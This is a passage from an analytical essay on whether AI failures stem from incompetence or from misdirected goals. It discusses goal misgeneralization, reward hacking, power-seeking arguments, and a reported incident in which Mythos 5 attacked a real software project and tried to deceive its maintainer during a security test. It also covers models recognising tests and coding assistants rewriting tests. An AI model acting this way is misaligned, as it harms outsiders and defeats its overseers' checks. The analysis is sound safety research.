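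| **Right goal** | Adds numbers and always forgets to carry | Adds numbers and slips in a different place each time |
| **Wrong goal** | Runs past the coin to the end of the level | Heads for the end of the level and gets stuck in different places |

RobertM makes this point about the networks in the valley. The smaller networks had more bias because they were less able to imitate the optimizer, and nothing suggests that they had a different goal. The larger ones were more skilled, but their lower bias does not show that they also had a better goal. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what distinction RobertM was drawing, and asked whether "propensity" meant an intention. If it does, the objection is correct, because one cannot infer a system's intention from its bias without knowing what the system was able to do.

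Varying behaviour isn't always a sign of incompetence either. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. The driver who tosses a coin to avoid a landmine is one example. A skilled opponent with harmful goals might also vary its methods to be unpredictable.

David Johnston, who defended the study in the same discussion, thinks the ratio is still informative. A system that is very good at reaching goals but has acquired the wrong one should usually pursue that goal consistently, unless acting randomly works better. Widely scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a model isn't competently pursuing a single wrong goal. He calls the study "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

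This inference seems reasonable for the models and tasks in the study. When a model gives several different wrong answers to the same science question, a lack of skill is a better explanation than a hidden preference for wrong answers. Combining attempts can reduce these errors, which further supports the incompetence thesis. The consistent errors that remain could belong in either row of the table.

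### When the objective itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues divide the bias further:

bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>.

The first part, bias<sub>mesa</sub>, is the average deviation of the model's behaviour from its training objective. It combines goal misgeneralization with any incompetence that pushes the results in a consistent direction. Other incompetence adds to the variance. The second part, bias<sub>spec</sub>, measures misspecification, which is the deviation of the training objective from what the designers intended.

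Suppose a tenant wants a room at 20°C, but the dial is set to 18 and the room averages 17, with a variance of 4. Then bias<sub>spec</sub> is −2 and bias<sub>mesa</sub> is −1. The total bias is −3, the error is 9 + 4 = 13, and error-incoherence is about 0.31. A perfect thermostat would hold the room at exactly 18, so the error would fall to 4, all of it due to the dial, and error-incoherence would be 0.

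The two parts can also cancel. If the dial is at 16° and the sensor reads 4° too low, the room will be at 20°, and repairing the sensor will make the room colder.

Hägele and colleagues believe misspecification played no meaningful part in their tasks, since an answer key or a set of software tests defined success. Where the training objective is poor, they worry that bias<sub>spec</sub> would become the main source of error as greater capability reduces the variance and bias<sub>mesa</sub> towards zero. This is the opposite of what the incompetence thesis predicts, because the error would remain after the incompetence had gone.

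Their expectation about bias<sub>mesa</sub> may be too optimistic. If the CoinRun agent had been better at running and jumping, it would only have reached the wall more reliably. Greater capability removes this kind of bias only if training, or the system's own understanding of what people want, also corrects the goal.

RobertM complained that the study assumes away deceptive AI systems, which would behave well during tests in order to pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the scheme covers such a system, whose failures would count as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome people do not want. But the tests might not detect this bias, since the system would make only ordinary mistakes during them, and its error-incoherence could be as high as an honest model's.

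Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises a related concern about models that keep passing standard tests while their answers slowly drift away from the facts. Someone who knew the right answers would see the drift as bias. But people in hospitals and banks often use a model because they do not have those answers, and Kinne argues that they cannot tell from consistency alone whether to trust it.

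Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires well-defined targets and is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They consider their results evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They make an exception for bad goals that people trained for, and conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecification has become relatively more important.

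## Whether an AI clever enough to be dangerous would do what was meant

A misspecified objective stays dangerous in a very capable system only if the system keeps pursuing it after working out that nobody intended it. Some critics of AI risk arguments think no truly intelligent system would do this. In their view, an AI that badly misunderstood its instructions would also be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

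### The dopamine drip

In a 2012 magazine article, Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximize human pleasure, that puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls this scenario and others like it logically incoherent. The argument, which Loosemore had also made in an earlier online article, has roughly these steps:

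1. People tell an AI to make them happy, and it decides to drug them all while they protest.
2. Anyone who understood the instruction would know that people's own wishes count, so the AI has misread its goal.
3. Misreading a goal this badly is gross incompetence.
4. A system this incompetent about one thing would be incompetent about others, including how to outwit the people trying to switch it off.
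5. So it could not overpower anybody.

Bill Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had described an AI that learns from pictures to recognize smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

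The fourth step is stronger than it may look. To avoid being switched off, an AI would have to predict what people will notice, believe and do. That takes much the same understanding of people as knowing what they mean by "happy", so it would be odd for an AI to be very good at predicting people and have no idea what they mean by the word.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and applied it to the designers as well. In Pinker's view, the frightening scenarios require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The scenarios also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes basic mistakes about what people want. Pinker adds that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

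That last claim helps only if the conflicting goals are the system's own. An AI that wanted both cheap electricity and quiet streets would be unintelligent if it sacrificed all the quiet for a trivial saving, but an AI that wanted only cheap electricity would have no conflict to resolve. Pinker could define intelligence to include respect for other people's goals, but then we would need another word for the ability to make plans that work, and an AI might have that ability without that respect.

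Incompetence in one subject also may not imply incompetence in another. The writer Richard Hanania, introducing an email exchange with Pinker, suggests that debates about general intelligence in psychology have led people to imagine a single linear scale running across species and machines. He offers this as a reason to doubt arguments for AI doom, but it also weakens the fourth step. If ability is not a single quantity, a system could be excellent at planning and poor at interpreting instructions.

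### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Rob Bensinger, who later wrote for MIRI, replied in 2013 to Loosemore's earlier article. He imagines a person asking a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values, with disastrous results. Bensinger points out that the genie may have understood the wish perfectly and not cared what the person meant, so the disaster need not show that it was too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it or full of hatred.

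An AI can have the skill to understand what people meant without having the goal of acting on it. It could predict exactly how its makers would object to the drip, and even know that they would wish they had programmed it differently, and still have no reason to stop. This argument rejects only the second of Loosemore's steps. The AI did not misread anything, so its behaviour is not evidence of incompetence. The two agents looking for diamonds differed in the same way, since both knew that the quartz was worthless but only one of them cared.

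It also answers Hibbard. Yudkowsky's AI might easily tell a smiley from a face, but its goal depends on a classifier trained on the pictures, and the classifier may accept both. Yudkowsky argued that even a million training pictures might not rule out every tiny smiley the AI could build.

Bensinger agrees that making an AI want whatever its makers meant would work, but thinks this is hard to do because the makers have to give the AI its first goals while it is still too limited to understand them. By the time it understands them well, those goals already determine how it uses that understanding. The makers could include an instruction to adopt better values later, but they would have to define "better", and any mistake in the definition would carry over too.

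Loosemore thought this missed the point, because the people who proposed the drip described an AI that sincerely tries to make humans happy and believes the drip will do it. A commenter objected that such an AI's goal had never been happiness as people understand it, and that if its goal was *Z* all along and the drip achieves *Z*, its behaviour is coherent. Loosemore replied that this was a different scenario from the one under discussion.

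Both were right about their own scenario. An AI whose goal is for people to be happy in the ordinary sense makes an enormous mistake if it drugs them against their will, but an AI whose goal is a high level of dopamine does not. Some of the original descriptions confuse the two by presenting the AI as benevolent and then giving it a plan that no benevolent person would consider. Correcting the description does not remove the danger, because the second AI would do just as much harm.

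### A system that knows it can be wrong

The 2014 paper also contains an argument that does not depend on the AI being benevolent. Loosemore claims that the scenarios assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which an AI that has reached a conclusion can never suspect that its reasoning went wrong. He argues that any intelligent system would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it cut many of its searches short and might have reached a different conclusion with more time.

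Suppose the programmers then tell the AI that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from an error. According to Loosemore, the scenario works only if the AI replies that it does not care. Such a system would be certain of its conclusions while knowing they are unreliable. Loosemore predicts that it would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

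This is a good argument about beliefs. An AI that took "make people happy" as an imperfect description of what its makers wanted would treat their protests as strong evidence against the drip. But Loosemore counts two different things as errors in reasoning: a false conclusion about how to reach a goal, and a design mistake that gave the system a goal its makers did not intend. A system can know that its reasoning is fallible, check it, and still correctly conclude that the drip produces the most dopamine. The programmers made the design mistake, and the AI can agree that they did without contradicting itself.

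A built-in check might still prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky had considered code that compares an AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended, and called it an extremely good idea. But he warned that an AI meant to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult people before acting would rewire them before asking. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore blames a hidden assumption that efficiency outranks every other directive, and says designers could simply rank it lower.

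Which of them is right depends on how the check works. If the AI needs the programmers' permission for every step, it must ask before rewiring them, and they will refuse. If it receives a score for how satisfied they are, rewiring them is an effective way to raise the score. Loosemore is therefore right that a safer design is conceivable. But it is safer because the AI's goals include the first kind of check, and intelligence alone would not put it there.

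### What language models changed

Bensinger's argument about timing assumed that people would have to write an AI's goals before it could understand them. Large language models have reversed that order. They learned to discuss ethics from human writing, well before anybody gave them much power. Developers can use that understanding in training, for example by having a model judge answers against a written list of principles.

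*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, opened a long debate about this. It is about whether MIRI's leading writers should now think alignment is easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and act within moral limits fairly well. Barnett's claim concerns how hard it is to specify human values, and he stresses that he isn't accusing these writers of having predicted that AI would fail to understand them. He argues that people can now ask a system which outcomes are good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. If they can extract human values from human writing this easily, then finding a goal worth giving an AI is easier than it looked.

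Nate Soares, whose earlier views were among those in question, replied that the hard part had always been finding goals that remain good when a powerful system pursues them to the limit, not answering questions such as what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares also estimated that choosing a goal was less than 20% of the whole problem.

Another commenter thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean what people report when asked, while MIRI used it to mean something closer to what people would want after ideal reflection. GPT-4 or a random passer-by can provide the first, but neither is reliable for the second.

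Barnett's point makes misspecification less of a problem in everyday cases. A language model can explain why the drip is a terrible idea, so nobody has to define happiness with a classifier trained on smiles. This helps less when a system is optimized against the model's answers, because the model's judgement can have flaws that strong optimization would find. And even with a good specification, training can still produce a system with a different goal, as the coin game showed.

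In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that it is logically possible for GPT-4 to understand human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes naturally, as it might in a person. Barnett does not infer that AI systems smarter than humans will be easy to align. The comparison with people is a reasonable starting point, but it also suggests testing whether a model does what people want in cases where it knows what that is.

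### Asking models about their own cheating

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a task METR had set. When METR asked the model ten times whether its approach matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. METR concluded that older examples of reward hacking might have occurred because systems misunderstood what their designers wanted, but that this no longer explained the behavior.

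Ten answers about one kind of cheating is a small sample, and a question can draw the model's attention to something it had not considered while working. Later tests produced less uniform answers. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about cheating it had detected, they often described it as allowed, even when they acknowledged what they had done. The institute thinks this may reflect genuine misunderstanding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called their actions acceptable on one occasion and unacceptable on another.

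If a model thinks a shortcut is allowed, better instructions should stop it from taking the shortcut. METR's result is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, but it does not show whether o3 had the user's intentions in mind when it cheated or recognized them only when asked.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's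 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

While working, the model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained what it did. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the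 exercise.

After an average of about four additions, the model's output stated more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 additions, however, the model continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section explicitly prohibiting an attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same situation to six other models. Five of them frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8.

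Anthropic restarted the task from a particular point in the record as part of its own assessment of the July runs. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 then began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The models behaved very differently in the same situation, so the design of the test cannot be the whole explanation.

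### A hundred other scenarios

To find out whether the July case was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises. Each had a permitted target and outsiders the model was supposed to leave alone. They recorded how often eight models tried to attack an outsider, and what reasons appeared in the models' written reasoning when they held back.

| Model | Attempted an attack on an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
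|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. If those reasons are genuine, GPT-5.5 might attack more often in an easier setting or once it was more skilled, which would mean its incompetence had been hiding a fault in its goals.

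The low rates for newer Anthropic models may also be misleading. Those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The low rates may reflect better behavior, or only a better ability to recognize tests. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

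### Was the model confused?

The most charitable explanation of the July incident is that Mythos 5 did not know the maintainer was real. Its mistake would then be one of perception, which would fit the incompetence thesis. In August, the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

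In some other cases, similar confusion was reasonable at first. In September Anthropic described four incidents from tests by an outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. However, Kumari reports that in one of these incidents Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as simulated despite evidence that they were real.

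If ignorance had caused the July attack, better information should have prevented it. In the replays, better information changed what the model said but not what it did. However, the replays were simulations, so a model that privately concluded this was correct, whatever the summary said. This is one reason the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study.

The model's arguments are also evidence that it wasn't simply confused. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Evidence that is equally likely whether the maintainer is human or artificial should not change the odds.

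Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. They call this *motivated reasoning*. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. But the direction of the errors is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and there is less need for bad arguments when the conclusion is true. Stronger evidence would be a model arguing just as badly that a simulated person was real, in a task where that conclusion was convenient.

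### Knowledge left unused, or a different goal

A second explanation is that Mythos 5 may have known that attacking strangers was wrong but did not use that knowledge during a long, difficult task, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to follow its own advice about measuring in the tower-building tests. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to tasks like this one, but they do not know enough about that training to check.

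The models' written reasoning gives this some support. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the models may never have considered the question that the researchers asked them. The outright prohibition also had a large effect, since 22 of the 25 runs with it did not end in an attack. But the prohibition was a new instruction as well as a reminder, so its success does not show that forgetfulness had been the problem.

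Forgetfulness cannot explain every attack, because in some runs the model considered the harm and attacked anyway. Sometimes a model gave up a plan against one party after thinking about the harm, and later attacked the maintainer. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh the risk to real people and noted that nothing connected the maintainer to the exercise. It then investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and went ahead with the attack.

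That pattern better fits a third explanation, that finishing the task mattered more to the model than its answers suggested. Järviniemi and colleagues think a pull towards completing assigned tasks is the most likely motive behind the biased reasoning, though they admit this is hard to establish. Such a pull would also explain why Mythos 5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. The late version of o3 that broke its promises to satisfy the grader had a similar priority.

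But the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 had some aversion to harming people, though it was too weak to outweigh the task and easily overcome by a poor excuse. A system that cared only about retrieving the data would not have needed to argue that its victim was imaginary, and it would have had little reason to obey the prohibition in most runs. One way to test this would be to ask the model whether the attack would hurt anybody and then let it continue in the same conversation. It should stop if it had overlooked the harm, but if the task mattered more, it should continue or find a reason why the harm was not real.

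This evidence relies heavily on what the models wrote, and written reasoning may not reveal what produced an action. The tests also cover only security exercises. Still, they show, on a small scale, the combination that Loosemore thought incoherent. The models could say what people would object to, were skilled enough to plan an attack, and often went ahead. Mythos 5 also counts against the idea that incompetence in one area must spread to the rest, because it planned better than the older models while reasoning worse about whom it was attacking. Its attack on the project failed, though, and attacking one maintainer is very far from overpowering humanity.

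## What the distinction changes in arguments about AI risk

Several further steps lie between an attack on one software project and a catastrophe for humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a leading version of them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation.
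2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

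The fourth premise requires a system that is skilled at pursuing a goal nobody intended. Carlsmith describes such behaviour as "unintended but still competent", and compares it to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target. His example of incompetence is a nuclear plant that melts down.

The fourth premise requires an AI that seeks power, not just one with a wrong goal. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but the AI is not trying to gain control of anything. The reason to expect more advanced systems to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all have a reason to seek it.

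In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent with a reason to seek something may have stronger reasons not to. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, but no one would need to fear it. The argument for AI risk requires a system that cares so little about people losing control, or so much about something else, that it would accept their permanent loss of control in exchange for power.

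*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the argument more credit. It considers the objection that a very capable system may find specialized ways to reach its goal that work better than accumulating power, but suggests that extreme power would probably still bring enough extra benefit to be worth seeking.

### If the incompetence thesis is true, or false

If the incompetence thesis is true as a prediction, harm disappears once a system with a fixed internal goal becomes capable enough. The fourth premise would then fail for the most capable systems, because any system skilled enough to take over would also be skilled enough to avoid doing harm. Loosemore reached a similar conclusion. The danger would come from moderately capable systems, which people might trust with a power station before the systems could run it well, and from people who misused AI. A pause in development could be a mistake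 if it prolonged that middle stage.

If the thesis is true only by definition, it has no effect on the argument. Someone who holds that a system cannot fail while it reaches its internal goal would have to call an AI takeover a success for the AI, but people would be just as powerless under either description. None of the six premises includes the claim that the system has failed. Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems, and suggests that one could, if necessary, drop the word "alignment" and talk only about unintended or catastrophic behaviour.

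If the thesis is false, as the ten-unit agent suggests, the fourth premise is possible but still needs support. How much harm a skilled system does depends partly on how wrong its objective is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove a simple limit. Let *G<sub>H</sub>*(*π*) be the value of a plan *π* to people and *G<sub>S</sub>*(*π*) its value according to the specified objective. Suppose that

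|*G<sub>S</sub>*(*π*) − *G<sub>H</sub>*(*π*)| ≤ *ε*

for every available plan. A system that picks the plan with the highest *G<sub>S</sub>* then costs people at most 2*ε* compared with the best plan. If *ε* is 0.5, for example, a plan worth 8 might score 7.5 and one worth 7.1 might score 7.6. The system would pick the second, and people would lose 0.9. However skilled it was, they could never lose more than 1.

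So strong optimization does not always turn a small error into a disaster. But the limit on the error has to hold for every available plan, including untested ones. In the diamond example, the judge was exactly right about the known seam and off by only 5 about the press, but off by 5,000 about the coated quartz.

### Trying to do what people want

Many researchers use a definition of alignment that deliberately leaves out competence. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI *A* aligned with an operator *H* when "*A* is trying to do what *H* wants it to do". This property, usually called *intent alignment*, depends on the AI's motives and not on its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it wrongly believes that *H* prefers them to oranges, it is still aligned. Learning more about *H* would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

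Christiano thinks many of the problems that a broader definition of alignment would include are much less urgent, and expects them to need different techniques. They may be less urgent because a well-meaning assistant that learns of its mistake will try to correct it. But Christiano's list of mistakes that an aligned AI might make includes building an unaligned AI. That mistake could be as bad as any problem his narrower definition was meant to isolate, and the assistant might not get a chance to correct it.

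The forum post *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026) uses two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to argue that a system can kill people while trying to do the right thing. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that tilted the nose down when it seemed too high. On both flights, faulty sensors indicated that the nose was too high when it was not, and MCAS pushed it down. Nobody had trained the pilots to stop the program, and they could not prevent the crashes, which killed more than 300 people. According to the post, MCAS was aligned because it was trying to do what its designers intended and only its information was wrong.

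"Trying" may be too strong a word here, because MCAS, like the thermostat beside the lamp, was too simple for anyone to say whether its goal was a safe angle or a safe reading. The crashes show that bad perception alone can be deadly when a system has enough power over events. But MCAS had no reason to stop engineers from repairing it, and a skilled system with an unintended goal might. That is a good reason to study motives separately, though people may still be unable to recover from a well-meaning system's first serious mistake.

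### Outer and inner alignment

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, divides the problem further in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020):

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment | A system that did perfectly by the training objective would have a goal that is good for people |
| Inner alignment | The goal that the system itself searches for ways to achieve fits the training objective |
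| Objective robustness | The goal that the system appears to pursue fits the training objective |
| Capability robustness | The system pursues its apparent goal well, even in new situations |

Misspecification is a failure of outer alignment, and the agent that ran past the coin lacked objective robustness. In Hubinger's scheme, inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness. Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment, which here means the system would do no harm if it pursued its apparent goal without mistakes. If the system also has capability robustness, it takes no actions people would judge bad.

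One reviewer questions that last step with the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher may be excellent at the job, so it is unclear which skill they lacked. Hubinger's scheme needs a standard for how well an agent must perform to count as competent, and his definition doesn't include one.

Researchers also disagree about which goal to use when judging a system's skill. Hubinger uses the apparent goal, inferred from the system's behaviour. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski proposes using the internal goal instead, because a definition of intent should not depend on what the system happens to bring about. A commenter adds that people see a system only in a limited range of situations. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in training could reasonably have concluded that it wanted coins. When it later ran past one, they would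 have judged it less skilled, although it was pursuing its internal goal as well as before.

Watching the system in more situations would help, but perhaps not enough. The same commenter cites a proof that an experimenter who could put an agent in every possible environment could work out its reward function, except for its scale. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, which rules out incompetence, so we cannot use the result to tell whether a failure came from the goal or from a lack of skill.

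The internal goal is the better standard when researchers can find one, because otherwise they may mistake a wrong goal for incompetence. But they may not always find one. Another commenter doubts that AI systems will search for ways to achieve a single explicit objective, and points out that people act intentionally without doing so. Even the CoinRun agent lacked a single internal goal.

### Will more capable systems be better aligned?

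A commenter on Hubinger's post doubts that robust skills and robust objectives are clearly separate, and expects performance to improve smoothly with more data, computing power and model capacity. If the commenter is right, developers could improve both skills and objectives at once by building better systems.

Thorstad offers some support for this. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also argues that systems misgeneralize less as they become more capable and encounter more kinds of situation. A simple agent may hoard keys and ignore chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute stronger coding agents' smaller gaps to a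 better understanding of what the tests were for.

But a model's explanation of why something is wrong is weak evidence that the model will not do it. In the replays of the July 2026 incident, several models could describe the harm an attack would do and often attacked anyway. GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the objection to the tumours. To learn whether that understanding would control its actions, researchers would have to give it a task where the harmful method worked best.

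*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier findings on which problems get worse with scale and which get better, and the results are mixed. Larger models are better at judging how likely their answers are to be right, and those trained on human feedback are harder to provoke into bad behaviour. But larger models also need fewer bad examples in a prompt before they break their rules. One study found that accuracy rises with scale but honesty does not.

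A remedy that helps smaller models can make larger ones worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to answer more consistently, using models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. In models with 70 billion parameters, it reduced hacking in none of the runs, and hacking increased on average. The researchers suggest that larger models carry out their hacks more coherently, so the hacks survive the training. The larger size had only ten runs for each fault, so this result needs to be replicated.

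*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a study in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was wrong, sometimes very suddenly. Sudden changes make it especially hard to predict a stronger system's behaviour from that of a weaker one.

An example from the discussion of Hubinger's post shows how this could happen. A weak robot with the goal of beating you at chess will study good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug your tea. The weak robot looks aligned because it cannot find the harmful plan. Greater capability should help when a system does harm because it has misunderstood what people want, but it removes a protection when the system was harmless only because it was weak. The claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities"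 is therefore too general as well.

### Accidents and hostile plans

If future failures mostly look like industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues suggested they might, developers should prioritise the defences that factories use, such as backups and independent checks. A system with hostile plans might get around those defences.

Even if most failures are accidents, the worst ones may not be. Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 failures, of which 999 are careless mistakes that cost $1,000 each and one is a skilful theft of $10 million. The theft is 0.1% of the failures but about 91% of the losses. Error-incoherence on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence about the worst thing a model might do on an unusual one.

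A highly competent system can also cause an accident. Sienicki and Sienicki use "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, and stress that the actions behind it need not be random. A system can carry out its task effectively and still cause exactly what its designers wanted to avoid, much as the rat bounty did in Hanoi.

The distinction still matters for deciding what to repair. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by "misdirected competence", and argue that a remedy for the first can make the second worse. For example, developers try to stop language models from making up facts, which reduces the spread of false information. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also be better at recognizing a test and hiding what it can do.

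This conflict is plausible, but its size is unknown. Jha and colleagues leave to future research the question of how much efforts to reduce made-up facts increase the abilities a model would need to deceive people. If the increase is small, it would be a poor reason to accept false answers in a hospital.

### What blunders show

Some people are not worried about AI because current systems make so many silly mistakes. In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Ozy Brennan argues that many of these mistakes come from training a system towards something other than what people wanted. The drone that shoots people in hats can aim well, and Brennan points out that a drone with bad aim would be much safer, since it would hit people only by chance.

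Brennan finds the same pattern in language models. They flatter users and agree too readily, although they are able to disagree, because the people who rated their answers in training tended to prefer agreement. Coding assistants sometimes rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program, because training rewarded them for passing tests. Brennan says that even when a model makes things up, its internal activity resembles its activity when it lies, which suggests it has some sign that the answer is unreliable. If Brennan is right, such failures can lead people to underestimate what a system could do if it were trying.

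The explanation does not fit every blunder. One of the researchers Hadshar interviewed thought it a matter of judgement whether a language model's falsehoods come from a faulty objective or a lack of ability. Brennan also allows that a coding assistant may sincerely try to help but fail to grasp that the user wants to keep certain files, which is ordinary incompetence. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* reports an audit of coding agents in which 14 of the 18 failures by small Qwen and Gemma models ended in a breakdown, such as repeating the same command or rereading files until they ran out of room, compared with only 12% of the failures by leading models. The small models' breakdowns are good evidence of weakness, because repeating a useless command would serve no likely goal.

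Real weakness at one task is still limited evidence of safety. Taking over the world would require many different skills and few serious mistakes, so frequent blunders are evidence against an imminent takeover. They are much weaker evidence against smaller disasters. MCAS could do only one thing, but it contributed to two fatal plane crashes by doing it at the wrong time.

### Developer and system as one controller

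A defender of the incompetence thesis can respond by counting the human designer as part of the system. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Edouard Harris proposes treating the designer and the AI as parts of one hierarchy. A researcher gives an agent an objective, the agent may build a second agent and give it another objective, and at each step the objective given may differ from what was intended. If we count the whole hierarchy as one controller whose goal is what the researcher wanted, a badly chosen objective is a mistake by one of its parts, so the AI's wrong goal counts as incompetence by the developer.

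Hubinger accepts this view as valid but does not find it very helpful, because the training process that produces a model is not trying to do anything. That is a fair point about training, but the researcher who chose the objective did have a goal.

The larger boundary makes it harder for developers to excuse a disaster by saying that the system did what they told it to do. It also draws attention to faults outside the software. The post about MCAS accepts that the aircraft as a whole was misaligned, since it included the broken sensors. Once the boundary also includes the pilots' training, it is harder to accept the post's suggestion that the crashes were not exactly the designers' fault, because Boeing had put the program into aircraft flown by some pilots who did not know it existed.

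However, calling the whole arrangement incompetent does not identify which part to improve, and the example of the ten-unit agent shows that improving the wrong part can do damage. The description also makes it easy to forget that the parts may work against each other. Unlike a heater whose thermostat is being repaired, an AI with its own goal might resist a change to that goal.

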